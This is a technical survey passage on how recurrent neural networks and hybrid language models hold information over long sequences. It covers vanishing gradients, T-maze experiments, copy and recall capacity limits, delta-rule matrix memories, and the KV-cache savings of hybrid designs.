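This is a case of the vanishing gradient problem. In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) study it alongside the exploding gradient problem, in which the error signal grows out of control as it travels back. They proposed clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, for exploding gradients. Clipping can't restore a gradient that has vanished, and for that problem they proposed a soft constraint during training.

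An LSTM can also hold a bit by rewriting it at every step, even if its forget gate is far from 1. Suppose a cell has a forget gate of 0.5, its other two gates are almost fully open, and its candidate is $\tanh(4h_{t-1})$. Then

$$c_t \approx 0.5\,c_{t-1} + \tanh(4\tanh(c_{t-1})).$$

A positive signal drives this cell to about +2 and a negative one to about −2, and the cell stays there indefinitely. But the effect of a small change to the cell halves at every step, so after 100 steps only about 10⁻³⁰ of the error signal is left. A network with these weights would solve the T-maze at any length, but the weights would be very hard to learn by gradient descent in a long corridor, even though the network only has to remember one bit.

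### What truncation removes

Truncated backpropagation causes a separate problem. Let $s_t$ be the full recurrent state, $W$ the network's weights and $\ell_T$ the error at the junction. The full gradient adds up the effect of the weights at every step:

$$\frac{d\ell_T}{dW} = \frac{\partial \ell_T}{\partial s_T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial s_{k-1}}\Big)\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial W}$$

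Here $\partial s_t/\partial W$ counts only the direct effect of the weights at step $t$. The term for $t=1$ contains the information about how the network should have stored the signal. With a corridor of 1,000 steps and segments of 50 steps, training keeps the terms for steps 951 to 1,000 and drops the other 950. It drops the first term even if the forget gate is 1, so the gradient would not have faded.

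If the state still carries a trace of the signal at step 950, the remaining terms can train the network to read it and to keep it for the last 50 steps. Because the network uses the same weights throughout the corridor, and the corridor looks the same everywhere, that training would also help it keep the signal during the earlier segments. But with a forget-gate bias of 1, only about 10⁻¹²⁹ of the signal is left on the direct path at step 950, which is far too little for ordinary computer arithmetic to register.

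*Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (2019) shows that if gradients shrink exponentially beyond the span of the network's memory, the error from truncation shrinks geometrically as segments get longer. The paper uses this result to choose the segment length during training. This rule could be misleading in the T-maze, though. An untrained LSTM forgets quickly, so a short segment gives almost the same gradient as the whole corridor, but neither gradient contains useful information about the signal. Longer segments help only once the gates let the signal through.

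Tallec and Ollivier (2017) correct the bias that truncation introduces into the gradient. They cut sequences at random points and scale up the error signals that are not cut off, so that the gradient is right on average. This does not stop an LSTM from forgetting.

### Starting with a long memory

The simplest way to slow the forgetting is to choose better starting values for the gates. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, show that a cell with a forget gate near $1-1/T$ remembers for about $T$ steps, in the sense that 37% of a value is left after that time. Their "chrono initialisation" draws each cell's starting biases at random:

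$$b_f \sim \log\big(\mathcal{U}[1,\,T_{\max}-1]\big), \qquad b_i = -b_f$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution and $T_{\max}$ is the longest delay the designer expects. With $T_{\max}=1{,}000$, about half the cells start with a memory of more than 500 steps, while a few start with a much shorter one.

Tallec and Ollivier arrived at this rule by asking what happens when a sequence is stretched in time. Just inserting a fixed number of blanks between the inputs may make an ordinary recurrent network fail at an easy task. A gated network can adapt by updating its state more slowly.

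Tallec and Ollivier tested chrono initialisation on LSTMs with 128 cells. In one task, the network had to reproduce ten characters after a delay of 500 or 2,000 steps. With a forget-gate bias of 1, it got stuck at the score of a network without memory, but with chrono initialisation it did much better. In another task, the network had to add two marked numbers from a sequence of 750, and it learned seven times faster with chrono initialisation. The method made little difference to predicting the next character of English text, where the scores were 1.37 and 1.38 bits per character. Tallec and Ollivier suspect that short-range patterns dominate in that task.

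The forget gate is the right part of the LSTM to adjust. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) cites two later analyses that found this gate has the most influence on an LSTM's time scale under more general conditions.

As *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) notes, chrono initialisation also makes the forget and input gates add up to 1 at the start, as they do by design in a GRU. A cell with a memory of 1,000 steps therefore begins with an input gate of about 0.001. This stops the cell from filling up with corridor images, but a signal lasting one step also enters at a thousandth of its strength. Training has to teach the gate to open for the signal, and it has no direct way to do so if truncation cuts off the first step.

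### Linear recurrence

Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, changed the recurrent update itself. In their linear recurrent unit (LRU), each number in the state evolves separately and linearly:

$$x_t = \lambda\, x_{t-1} + \gamma\,(B u_t)$$

The vector $u_t$ is the input, $B$ is a learned matrix and $\gamma$ scales the input. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is a complex number whose magnitude acts like a forget gate, because an input shrinks by a factor of $|\lambda|^n$ over $n$ steps. Unlike a forget gate, $\lambda$ doesn't depend on the input. Nonlinear layers between the recurrent ones do the rest of the processing. The design closely resembles state-space models, the family of linear recurrent networks that inspired it.

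The network learns a number $\nu$ and computes $|\lambda| = \exp(-\exp(\nu))$, which is always below 1. This lets $|\lambda|$ start very close to 1 without training pushing it above 1, where the state would grow exponentially. On Pathfinder, a task about following lines in images, this change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 93.5%.

A state that hardly fades also accumulates everything it receives. With random inputs, its average squared size grows by a factor of $1/(1-|\lambda|^2)$, or about 7,000 for $|\lambda|=0.99993$. Orvieto and colleagues therefore initialize $\gamma$ to $\sqrt{1-|\lambda|^2}$, which cancels the growth.

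Their hardest test was PathX, a version of the line-following task in which the network receives an image as a sequence of 16,000 pixels. The LRU reached 94.2% with both the scaling and a state whose numbers started out oscillating slowly. With the scaling alone, it began to learn the training images but failed on new ones, and without the scaling it did no better than chance.

Linear recurrence also reduces the need for truncation, because a computer can calculate many of its steps in parallel. On one image task, diagonal linear networks trained about eight times as fast as an ordinary recurrent network. Faster training makes using whole sequences more practical, although the memory required still grows with their length.

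### Longer memories are more sensitive

Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, found another difficulty, which remains even when gradients neither vanish nor explode along the sequence. Take the simplest linear memory, $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t$, with a real $\lambda$ and independent random inputs of variance 1. Their formulas then reduce to

$$\mathbb{E}[h^2] = \frac{1}{1-\lambda^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{dh}{d\lambda}\right)^2\right] = \frac{1+\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3}.$$

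Raising $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 0.9999 makes the memory 100 times longer. The typical size of the state grows tenfold, from 7 to 71, but its sensitivity to $\lambda$ grows a thousandfold, from about 500 to 500,000. Zucchet and Orvieto call this growth in sensitivity the curse of memory. It happens because the network applies the same $\lambda$ at every step, so the effect of a small change to $\lambda$ accumulates over the length of the memory. The effect is stronger when successive inputs are alike, as they are in a corridor.

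They then trained networks to imitate small linear systems with long memories. A fully connected linear network struggled, while an LRU did much better with a tenth of the parameters. Most of the difference came from splitting the state into small blocks that don't affect one another. This confines the sensitivity to a few parameters, which an optimiser can handle by adapting its step size to each one.

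The gates in LSTMs and GRUs give some protection. The closer a sigmoid's output is to 1, the less it reacts to a change in its input, which offsets the growing sensitivity. In the simple model above, if a sigmoid produces $\lambda$, a small change to the sigmoid's input changes the state by the same proportion whether $\lambda$ is 0.99 or 0.9999. In GRUs with chrono initialisation, Zucchet and Orvieto found that the size of the gradients stayed constant as the memory got longer, and preliminary tests on LSTMs showed the same trend. These measurements are from the start of training, and the theory does not cover how much a network can store.

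### When a linear memory is enough

The belief vector described earlier has a nonlinear update in general, but Zhao and colleagues prove that a linear memory can reproduce the vector exactly, in logarithmic form, when the world is deterministic.

The reason is easiest to see when each action moves every hidden state to a different next state. In the general update, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the ways it could have reached each state. If there is only one way, the sum has a single term, and taking logarithms leaves

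$$w_t = P_{a_{t-1}}\, w_{t-1} + \log e(o_t).$$

The matrix $P$ only reorders the entries of $w$, and $e(o_t)$ lists how likely the new observation is in each state. Reordering doesn't shrink anything, so all the eigenvalues of $P$ have magnitude 1. In a T-maze, a hidden state consists of the agent's position and the correct side, and a step to the right changes only the position. The evidence from the signal therefore moves along with the agent without weakening. Zhao and colleagues give the passive T-maze as an example of an environment where linear memory works well.

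They also study worlds in which something unexpected happens with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. Here the memory should multiply its old contents by $1-\delta$ and add the new evidence with weight $\delta$. With a suitable $\delta$, the memory's long-run error rate is proportional to $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, as it is for the best nonlinear method.

That second result would not help an agent that sees its signal only once. In the two-state example with $\varepsilon = 0.004$, the better of the two valid settings keeps about 87% of the old contents per step, so about a millionth of a single signal would remain after 100 steps. The proof also assumes that the agent's observations keep distinguishing between the hidden states, but a T-maze corridor looks the same whichever side is correct.

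Training may fail to find a suitable linear memory even when one exists. Zhao and colleagues tested this in a game with 12 positions on a ring, where the agent received noisy signals from four beacons and sometimes slipped. The agent scored higher with a memory of 12 numbers that they built from the game's rules than with a learned state-space memory of 256 numbers.

### Remembering and assigning credit

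Ni and colleagues used T-mazes to separate two abilities that researchers often test together. One is memory, which they measure by how far back the agent has to look. The other is credit assignment, working out which earlier action led to a reward, which they measure by how many steps pass before the best action has earned more reward than the others. In the passive T-maze, the memory length is the whole episode, but the credit assignment length is one step, because the agent loses points immediately for any wrong move in the corridor.

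In the active version, the signal is one step to the left of the starting point. The agent has to step left to see it before walking right, and this detour is rewarded only at the end of the episode. Both lengths now equal the whole episode.

The team trained LSTMs and transformers by reinforcement learning, with 128 units per layer and ten runs for each setting, and tested each agent at the corridor length used in its training. The transformers solved the passive T-maze at every length up to 1,500 steps, while the LSTMs began to fail at 250.

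Truncation is unlikely to explain the LSTMs' failure, since the team set the context length to the full episode. An agent with no memory can score 0.5 by walking to the end and guessing, but the LSTMs scored lower, so they must have had trouble with walking as well as remembering. This suggests that training itself had become unstable or had stalled. The team tried one, two and four layers, and a single layer worked best. Repeating the test with chrono initialisation would be a natural follow-up, since a forget-gate bias of 1 would leave only about 10⁻³⁴ of the signal on the direct path after 250 steps.

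In the active T-maze, both kinds of agent failed at 250 steps. The transformers could remember for that long in the passive version, and in the active one they still reached the junction, so Ni and colleagues conclude that the transformers had not learned to make the detour. Transformers did better at around 100 steps, and extra layers increased their advantage there but did not help at 250.

The transformers' advantage in memory was much smaller when the agents had to work from images. In one task, the agent saw a colour, collected apples for a while and then had to choose the door of that colour. Transformers did slightly better than LSTMs at delays of more than 120 steps, but both were close to the one-in-three success rate of guessing. The apples supplied most of the reward, so the agents had little incentive to learn the colour. At a delay of 1,000 steps, around 30% of the LSTM runs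 failed with numerical errors. LSTMs usually needed less experience than transformers to learn simulated movement tasks that required only a few steps of memory.

### A million steps with stored entries

Two later systems reached 100% success in corridors of a million steps after training in very short ones. Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *ELMUR*, added a stored memory to every layer of a transformer. The model processes an episode in segments. Within a segment, it reads the memory by attention, and at the end it writes to one of a fixed number of slots. It fills the empty slots first. After that, it updates the slot that has gone longest without a change:

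$$m_{\text{updated}} = \beta\, m_{\text{new}} + (1-\beta)\, m_{\text{old}}$$

For the million-step test, Cherepanov and colleagues trained the model on three segments of ten steps each, 30 steps in all. In a second experiment, they trained it on seven ranges of corridor lengths between 9 and 900 steps and tested it on eleven lengths from 9 to 9,600. The model succeeded every time, for every combination of training range and test length.

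Each slot changes far less often than an LSTM's cell, about once every $ML$ steps with $M$ slots and segments of $L$ steps. For small $\beta$, half of an old entry remains after roughly $ML\ln 2/\beta$ steps. With ten slots and ten-step segments, a half-life of a million steps would need a $\beta$ of 0.00007. This estimate is conservative because the model computes a slot's new content partly from its old content, so it can write the signal back each time, much as the LSTM cell with a forget gate of 0.5 rewrites its bit.

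ELMUR also cuts the error signal between segments, as truncated backpropagation does. Read literally, the paper's description means that the model cannot learn from a mistake at the junction how to store the signal better in the first segment. It can still learn to read whatever the first segment stored, and because the signal is a single bit, almost any way of storing it may be enough. The same cuts harm an ordinary LSTM more, because its state may hold no trace of the signal by the last segment.

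The result is not directly comparable with Ni and colleagues' 1,500 steps, because ELMUR learned by imitating demonstrations of correct behaviour and did not have to discover from rewards that the signal mattered. On POPGym, a set of 48 puzzles and control tasks, an LSTM that also learned by imitation had a total score of 9.0, fairly close to ELMUR's 10.4. Most of the difference came from the puzzles.

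ELMUR's memory was also less reliable when it had more colours to distinguish. In a simulated robot task that required remembering a cube's colour, it succeeded in 89% of trials with three colours but only 23% with nine, where guessing would give about 11%.

The usual approach, frame stacking, gives the agent its most recent observations and drops the oldest one at each step. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) proposes adaptive stacking, which lets the agent choose which observation to drop. The agent learns this choice from rewards, just as it learns how to move. The error signal doesn't have to travel back through a recurrent state to the start of the corridor.

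In the T-maze, an agent can act perfectly with two slots, one for the signal and one for the current view. It can't tell from these how far it still has to walk, so it can't predict its future reward accurately, but the right action is the same at every point in the corridor.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained agents for a million steps in a corridor of length 16, then tested them in one of length 1,000,000. Agents that kept two adaptively chosen observations succeeded in every trial, whether the network that read those observations was a simple feedforward network, an LSTM or a transformer. Agents that kept the latest 16 observations failed with all three networks.

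| System | Learned from | Training length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (Ni and colleagues) | reward | same as in the test | began to fail at 250 steps |
| Transformer (Ni and colleagues) | reward | same as in the test | solved up to 1,500 steps |
| ELMUR | demonstrations | 30 steps | 100% at 1,000,000 steps |
| Adaptive stacking, two slots | reward | 16 steps | 100% at 1,000,000 steps |

Frame stacking could not have worked for the feedforward network or the transformer, because the signal had left their window long before the agent reached the junction. The LSTM's failure may have had more to do with its training. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained agents in corridors of random length, an LSTM with frame stacking also worked in corridors longer than any it had trained in. They suggest that the agents trained at a single length may have overfitted.

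Once an agent has learned to leave the signal in its slot, it faces the same decision at every further step of the corridor, so a rule that works for 16 steps can work for a million. An LSTM with a forget gate of exactly 1, or one that rewrites its stored bit, would have the same advantage. The hard part is learning the rule during training. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that agents with a fixed number of slots had more trouble learning what to keep as the corridors got longer, and that extra slots made it easier.

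The active T-maze shows another advantage of choosing what to keep. An untrained agent may wander for any length of time between seeing the signal and reaching the junction, so no fixed window of recent observations is guaranteed to include the signal. Two slots are still enough for an agent that can choose to keep the signal. In a continuing version of this maze, adaptive stacking with two slots matched the returns of frame stacking with a window as long as the maze required.

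The method also worked with a simulated robot arm that saw its target only briefly after each change of position. With four slots, it learned to remember the target for 50 steps and could still remember it after a million steps. In training, it did better than an agent that received all of the last 50 observations. But the team had to choose the number of slots in advance, and in both this task and the T-maze, a handful of observations contained everything the agent needed.

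## Copying a long string back from memory

Copying a long string takes far more memory than the T-maze, where an agent has to remember only one bit, which fits in any recurrent state. In the copy task, a model reads $L$ random symbols from an alphabet of $D$, then a marker, and has to output the same symbols in the same order. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) used this task to compare transformers with models whose state has a fixed size, including an LSTM. A model with a fixed-size state can't copy a long enough string, however much it is trained.

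In a related task, associative recall, the model has to produce only one item. It reads $n$ key-value pairs, such as names with phone numbers, then receives one of the keys and has to produce its value. The office robot faces much the same problem, because it takes the tour before it knows which object someone will ask about.

### Counting states

A state of $B$ bits has at most $2^B$ different values. Once the string has ended, everything the model outputs depends on that state. If two strings lead to the same state, the model gives the same output for both, so it copies at least one of them wrongly. It can therefore copy at most $2^B$ of the $D^L$ possible strings. Jelassi and colleagues turn this into a theorem about random strings:

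$$P(\text{error}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2^B}{D^L}$$

A copy with even one wrong symbol counts as an error. If $B$ is less than $L\log_2 D - 1$, the model fails on more than half of all strings, and each further missing bit halves the maximum share it can copy. A state that is ten bits too small can copy at most one string in 1,024. Perfect copying therefore needs a state that grows in proportion to the length of the string.

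The theorem holds for any update rule and any number of weights. Everything the network carries from one step to the next counts towards $B$, but the weights don't, because they are the same for every string.

An LSTM with 512 cells and 16 bits per number has 8,192 bits in its cell values. A random symbol from an alphabet of 32 carries 5 bits, so the cells can hold at most about 1,638 symbols. The LSTM also carries its output vector $h$ forward, which raises the limit to about 3,277. Both figures assume the network uses every bit perfectly. A 512-number embedding of one camera frame also takes 8,192 bits at this precision, so the cells have room for exactly one uncompressed embedding.

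The layout of a maze takes far fewer bits to store. A 10×10 grid has 90 places for a wall between horizontal neighbours and 90 between vertical neighbours, so the walls need at most 180 bits. Four goal positions add about 27 bits. Together they take up 2.5% of the 8,192 bits, which leaves about 80 bits to describe what each square looks like. This supports the earlier point that the LSTM in the 2018 mazes probably did not fail for lack of memory capacity.

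These 207 bits are enough only for a network that has learned to turn video into a floor plan. A network that hasn't learned this would have to store the video in some rawer form and would run out of room much sooner. Capacity becomes the obstacle when the details are unpredictable and it isn't yet clear which of them the network will need.

### Late questions and unpredictable details

Jelassi and colleagues tested whether it matters when a model learns what to look for. In one task, a model read a string, then a short sequence taken from it, and had to output the symbols that had followed that sequence in the string. Fixed-state models trained on strings of at most 30 symbols did poorly on longer ones. The team then put the short sequence before the string, so a model could wait for it to appear and ignore everything else. With this order, the fixed-state models handled longer strings perfectly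 and beat two of the transformer variants.

To test how the predictability of text affects copying, the team asked language models to repeat passages from web pages. They compared the Pythia transformers with Mamba, a state-space model whose update depends on its input, all trained on the same collection of text. Even the smallest transformer copied far better than the largest Mamba. When the team shuffled the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, all the models got worse, but Mamba declined more. The largest Mamba could not copy a single shuffled passage of 300 tokens (words or parts of words).

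This weakness had not shown up in ordinary language modelling, perhaps because most next-token predictions don't require exact recall of something much earlier. The Mamba models were slightly better at these predictions than Pythia models of similar size.

### Failing well below the limit

A transformer avoids the counting limit by keeping an entry for every symbol. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies by lookup. It takes the last $n$ symbols it has written, finds the same sequence in the original string and outputs the symbol that comes next. Copying can fail only if a sequence of $n$ symbols occurs twice in the original string, which has probability below $L^2 D^{-n}$ for random strings. With 300 random letters and $n=5$, this probability is less than 0.8%.

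Transformers seem to learn something similar. On strings with deliberately repeated sequences, a trained transformer's accuracy stayed about the same for repeats of up to four symbols and began to fall at five.

The team then trained models to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers and Mamba had about 160 million parameters each. The LSTM had about 40 million, because the team could not train a larger one successfully. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as Mamba, and the LSTM never learned to copy strings of 300 letters.

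The LSTM's state was large enough to hold the string. A string of 300 random letters contains about 1,410 bits, which would fit in forty-five 32-bit numbers, and an LSTM with 40 million parameters has well over a thousand cells, however its layers are arranged. The LSTM also learned to copy shorter strings, so the difficulty was in learning to write 300 letters into the state and read them back in order.

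Even when fixed-state models learned to copy, their method worked only at the lengths seen in training. Every model trained on strings of up to 50 symbols until it made no mistakes. The accuracy of the LSTM and Mamba then dropped to zero on slightly longer strings. The transformers' accuracy fell more slowly, and one with a position encoding designed for this task was almost perfect at 1,000 symbols. The transformer with the widely used rotary encoding did much worse than the other transformers, so storing every symbol did not guarantee success at new lengths.

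A transformer with 410 million parameters was also more reliable than a Mamba with 2.8 billion at looking up numbers in a phone book of 70 or more entries. Seventy ten-digit phone numbers contain at most about 2,300 bits, and the names add more, but Jelassi and colleagues note that the large Mamba models had room to store much longer texts than they could copy.

### The impossibility triangle

Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, extends the counting argument to recall that is allowed some mistakes. His theorem says that no model can have all three of these properties:

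- The work per step does not grow with the length of the sequence.
- The size of the state does not grow either.
- The number of pairs the model can recall reliably grows in proportion to the length.

The proof assumes that the values are random and independent, and that the model answers from its state and the queried key alone. It has three steps. A state of $B$ bits can contain at most $B$ bits of information about the values. To give the right value with probability $1-\varepsilon$, out of $V$ possible values, the state must contain at least $(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1$ bits about it. Because the values are independent, these amounts add up over all $n$ pairs:

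$$n \;\le\; \frac{B}{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1}$$

For the LSTM cells above, with 32 possible values and 90% accuracy, the limit is about 2,340 pairs.

Zhou also assumes that the update cannot magnify small differences between states too strongly. This assumption is meant to prevent a model from storing unlimited information in the decimal places of a single number, which finite precision already prevents on a real computer.

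The "triangle" is a conflict between two properties, a fixed-size state and recall. The proof doesn't depend on the amount of work per step, so a fixed-size state would limit recall even if the model had unlimited time to compute. In Zhou's example of giving up only speed, the model keeps a small summary and rereads the whole input for each question. That requires storing the input, but Zhou does not count this storage as part of the state. A robot that saves its video to disk and searches it later has a stored memory that grows with the length of the video.

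The proof also has a gap at low accuracy, where the denominator can be negative. Zhou states that it is positive whenever the model does better than guessing, but with 32 values, guessing gives 3% accuracy, and at 10% accuracy the denominator is −0.5. A tighter form of the same inequality fixes this, and the result for high accuracy is unaffected.

Zhou's experiments confirm that fixed-state models can have trouble with recall, but they are far too small to test the theoretical limit. He trained small models on sequences of 32 tokens, which had room for at most ten pairs. The transformer recalled all ten with at least 90% accuracy. Gated linear attention, a recurrent model with a matrix as its state, recalled nine, a simpler matrix model recalled three, and Mamba recalled only one. The formula would allow these fixed-state models at least 18,724 pairs, and the task has only 32 possible keys,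 so the differences must come from how the models write and read, or from how well they trained.

### A matrix instead of a list

An LSTM needs many weights to carry a large state. With $n$ cells, it has $4n^2$ recurrent weights. To carry 16,384 numbers in $c$ and $h$ together, it would need 8,192 cells and about 268 million recurrent weights. A matrix state can hold the same 16,384 numbers in a 128×128 grid, and the network only has to produce a key and a value of 128 numbers each to write to it.

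The simplest rule, linear attention, adds each new pair to the matrix $S$ and reads it by multiplying with a query $q$:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

Suppose the keys have length 1. Reading with key $k_i$ gives

$$S k_i = v_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (k_j \cdot k_i)\, v_j.$$

The sum is interference, which disappears if all the keys are at right angles to one another, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such keys. A matrix memory can therefore return inaccurate values long before it runs out of bits.

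Two overlapping keys show the problem. Let $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, whose dot product is 0.6. The first should return +1, for "turn right", and the second −1, for "turn left". Each value is a single number, so the matrix has one row. Multiplying each key by its value and adding the results gives $S = (1,0) - (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, -0.8)$. The first key then returns 0.4 and the second −0.4. The signs are still right, but a few more overlapping keys could flip them.

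The delta rule first checks what the memory already returns for the new key, then stores only the difference:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The number $\beta_t$ sets how much of the error to correct. With $\beta = 1$, the new key returns exactly the right value. In the example, the memory holds $(1, 0)$ after the first write, so the second key returns 0.6 instead of −1. Correcting the error of −1.6 gives $S = (0.04, -1.28)$:

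| Rule | First key (should be 1) | Second key (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Delta rule, each pair once | 0.04 | −1 |
| Delta rule, each pair twice | 0.65 | −1 |
| Delta rule, many repetitions | close to 1 | −1 |

The delta rule got the newer pair right but made the older one inaccurate. The matrix $S = (1, -2)$ returns both values exactly, but a single pass did not produce it. The rule works best when a network learns to give different items nearly perpendicular keys. It also lets the network replace a value. If the first key appears again with the value −1, simple addition leaves +1 − 1 = 0, while the delta rule leaves −1.

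Gated versions add forgetting. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that several recent language models use, first multiplies the old memory by a number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, then applies the delta rule to the result:

$$\bar S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = \bar S_t + \beta_t\,(v_t - \bar S_t k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

This $\alpha_t$ is a forget gate, so old pairs fade as they do in an LSTM. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces this single number with a separate forgetting rate for each dimension of the key. This version, Kimi Delta Attention, can let some parts of the memory fade quickly while others last. On small tests of recall and of writing a string backwards, it learned much faster than Gated DeltaNet. Mamba2, which has decay but no delta rule, failed on these tests.

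Other designs change how a network erases. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) sets the strengths of erasing and writing separately, instead of using a single $\beta_t$ for both. Its average score on language and common-sense tests was 53.1, compared with 52.1 for the original. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lets $\beta_t$ go up to 2, where the update reverses the sign of what the memory held for that key, so the network can track something that switches back and forth. In a smaller test model, the change reduced the training text needed to reach a given prediction error by only about 1%.

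All these rules are closely related to test-time training. The delta rule is one step of gradient descent on the error $\tfrac12\lVert S k_t - v_t\rVert^2$, with $\beta_t$ as the step size. The network is thus training its matrix, while it runs, to return the right value for each key. Test-time training can also replace the matrix with a small neural network $f_W$ and update its weights in the same way:

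$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta_t\, \nabla_W\, \tfrac12 \big\lVert f_{W}(k_t) - v_t \big\rVert^2$$

The gradient is taken at the old weights $W_{t-1}$, and $\eta_t$ is the step size. A small network can represent links between keys and values that a matrix cannot. But the network's capacity is still at most its number of weights times the bits per weight, as Zhou points out in reply to claims that such models escape the trade-off.

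### Thirty-two pairs in 32 KiB

Larson (2026), in *Constant-Memory Recall*, shows that a model with a small matrix state can recall dozens of new word pairs almost perfectly. Each episode linked 32 randomly chosen words in a circle, so that every word was a key and the next word was its value. The model read these links in random sentences of seven tokens each, 224 tokens in all, and then had to name the word that came after a given word in the circle. It had two layers, each with a 64×64 matrix that it updated by the delta rule, and the two matrices together took up 32 KiB.

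When choosing among the episode's 32 words, the model was right 99.95% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. Adding filler until the text before the question was 1,798 tokens long made almost no difference. When Larson erased the first matrix just before the question, accuracy fell to between 0.02% and 3.4%, depending on the training run. Erasing the second matrix instead hardly changed accuracy, so the model was answering from the first.

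Choosing one of 32 words takes 5 bits, so all the answers together need at most 160 bits, far fewer than the 262,144 the matrices hold. The test came closer to the limit on separate keys, because 64 dimensions have room for only 64 perpendicular keys. Larson also tried 48 pairs, and the model did no better than guessing, but it had only a quarter of the training. The filler contained no new pairs, so the longer texts tested how long the memory lasted, not how much more it could store.

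Larson also trained a transformer, and it did no better than guessing even though its cache contained the whole text. He tried eleven configurations with up to 44.6 million parameters and 60,000 training steps, and none learned the task. Small transformers learned recall in Zhou's experiments, and Jelassi and colleagues' transformers learned to copy hundreds of letters, so the failure must come from this task or its training. Larson does not identify the cause.

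One likely reason is that the matrix model's keys gave every word a distinctive address before training began. Larson built each key from a learned part and a fixed random vector for the word, and gave the random vector more weight. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.125, so the addresses interfered little. Larson does not mention any such vectors for the transformer, which would have had to learn both how to address the words and how to search for them.

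The circular arrangement may have made the search harder. Each word appears twice in the text, once as a key and once as a value, so a transformer that only searches for the word in the question will match both places and must still distinguish the one followed by the answer. It also has to connect words several tokens apart before any search can improve its answers, and until it does, the training signal is weak.

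Larson could check these explanations with simple tests, such as removing the fixed vectors from the matrix model, giving them to the transformer, or starting with a few pairs and adding more during training. The other baseline, a recurrent network that stores 64 numbers per layer, also failed, but it had only 1/64 of the matrix model's memory and wrote to its memory differently. Neither comparison shows that matrix memory needs less space than attention for the same recall.

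### Hybrids in large language models

Several recent language models combine recurrent memory with explicit stored memory. Most of their layers are recurrent, but every few layers an ordinary attention layer stores a key and a value for every token in what is called the KV cache. The usual reason for keeping some attention, as given by Upstage, is that it provides exact recall that purely recurrent layers lack.

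In a small experiment by Zhou, a four-layer Mamba recalled one of ten pairs. It recalled seven when one of its layers was replaced with attention, and all ten with two attention layers.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale with Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that uses three recurrent layers for every attention layer. This design cuts the KV cache by up to 75% and lets the model generate text up to six times as fast after a million tokens. Part of the speedup comes from using the freed memory to serve more requests at once.

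They compared it with models of the same size, each trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. RULER is a set of artificial tests of finding and combining facts in long texts, and the second column averages RULER and seven other long-text scores. All the texts were up to 128,000 tokens long:

| Model | RULER | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in every layer | 81.3 | 52.2 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 80.5 | 51.2 |
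| Kimi Linear with rotary position encoding | 78.8 | 51.8 |
| Kimi Linear | 84.3 | 54.5 |

The hybrid did better than full attention, which stores everything in every layer, so its advantage can't come from greater capacity. Much of the advantage came from how the model handles word order. Kimi Linear's attention layers have no position encoding and rely on the recurrent layers for order. When Zhang and colleagues added rotary encoding to the attention layers, the hybrid's RULER score fell below that of full attention. Without it, Kimi Linear still did slightly worse than full attention on three of the eight long-text scores. The comparison includes no model made entirely of recurrent layers, so it doesn't show how much of the recall depends on the attention layers.

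The team also varied the ratio of recurrent to attention layers in a smaller model. Perplexity on new text, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 5.65 with three recurrent layers per attention layer, 5.66 with one, 5.70 with seven and 5.82 with fifteen. It was 5.77 with attention alone. The team trained these models on texts of only 4,096 tokens, so the best ratio for recall over much longer texts could differ.

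Much larger models have since used the design. Kimi K3, which is built on Kimi Delta Attention, has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens (Kimi, 2026). *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the model's technical report, gives the same ratio of three recurrent layers to one attention layer. Upstage's Solar Open 2 has 250 billion parameters, 36 recurrent layers and 12 attention layers.

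If Solar Open 2 uses 16-bit numbers and 128×128 state matrices, its recurrent states take 72 MiB at any text length. Its attention cache grows by 48 KiB per token, so it becomes larger than the recurrent states after about 1,500 tokens, a point that *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) calls the crossover length. At a million tokens the cache reaches 48 GiB, compared with 192 GiB if every layer used attention. The hybrid needs about a quarter of the memory, but its total still grows with the length of the text, as the counting argument requires of any model with unlimited exact recall.

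Recurrent layers are not the only way to shrink the cache. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compares three models of similar size at 256,000 tokens:

| Design | Layers that store every token | KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 32 of 32 | 32 GiB |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 7 of 28 | 7 GiB |
| Hybrid with sliding windows | 5 of 32 | 5 GiB |

In the last design, the other 27 layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens. This design needs less memory than the recurrent hybrid because fewer of its layers store the whole text. The comparison covers only memory use, so it doesn't show which model recalls more.

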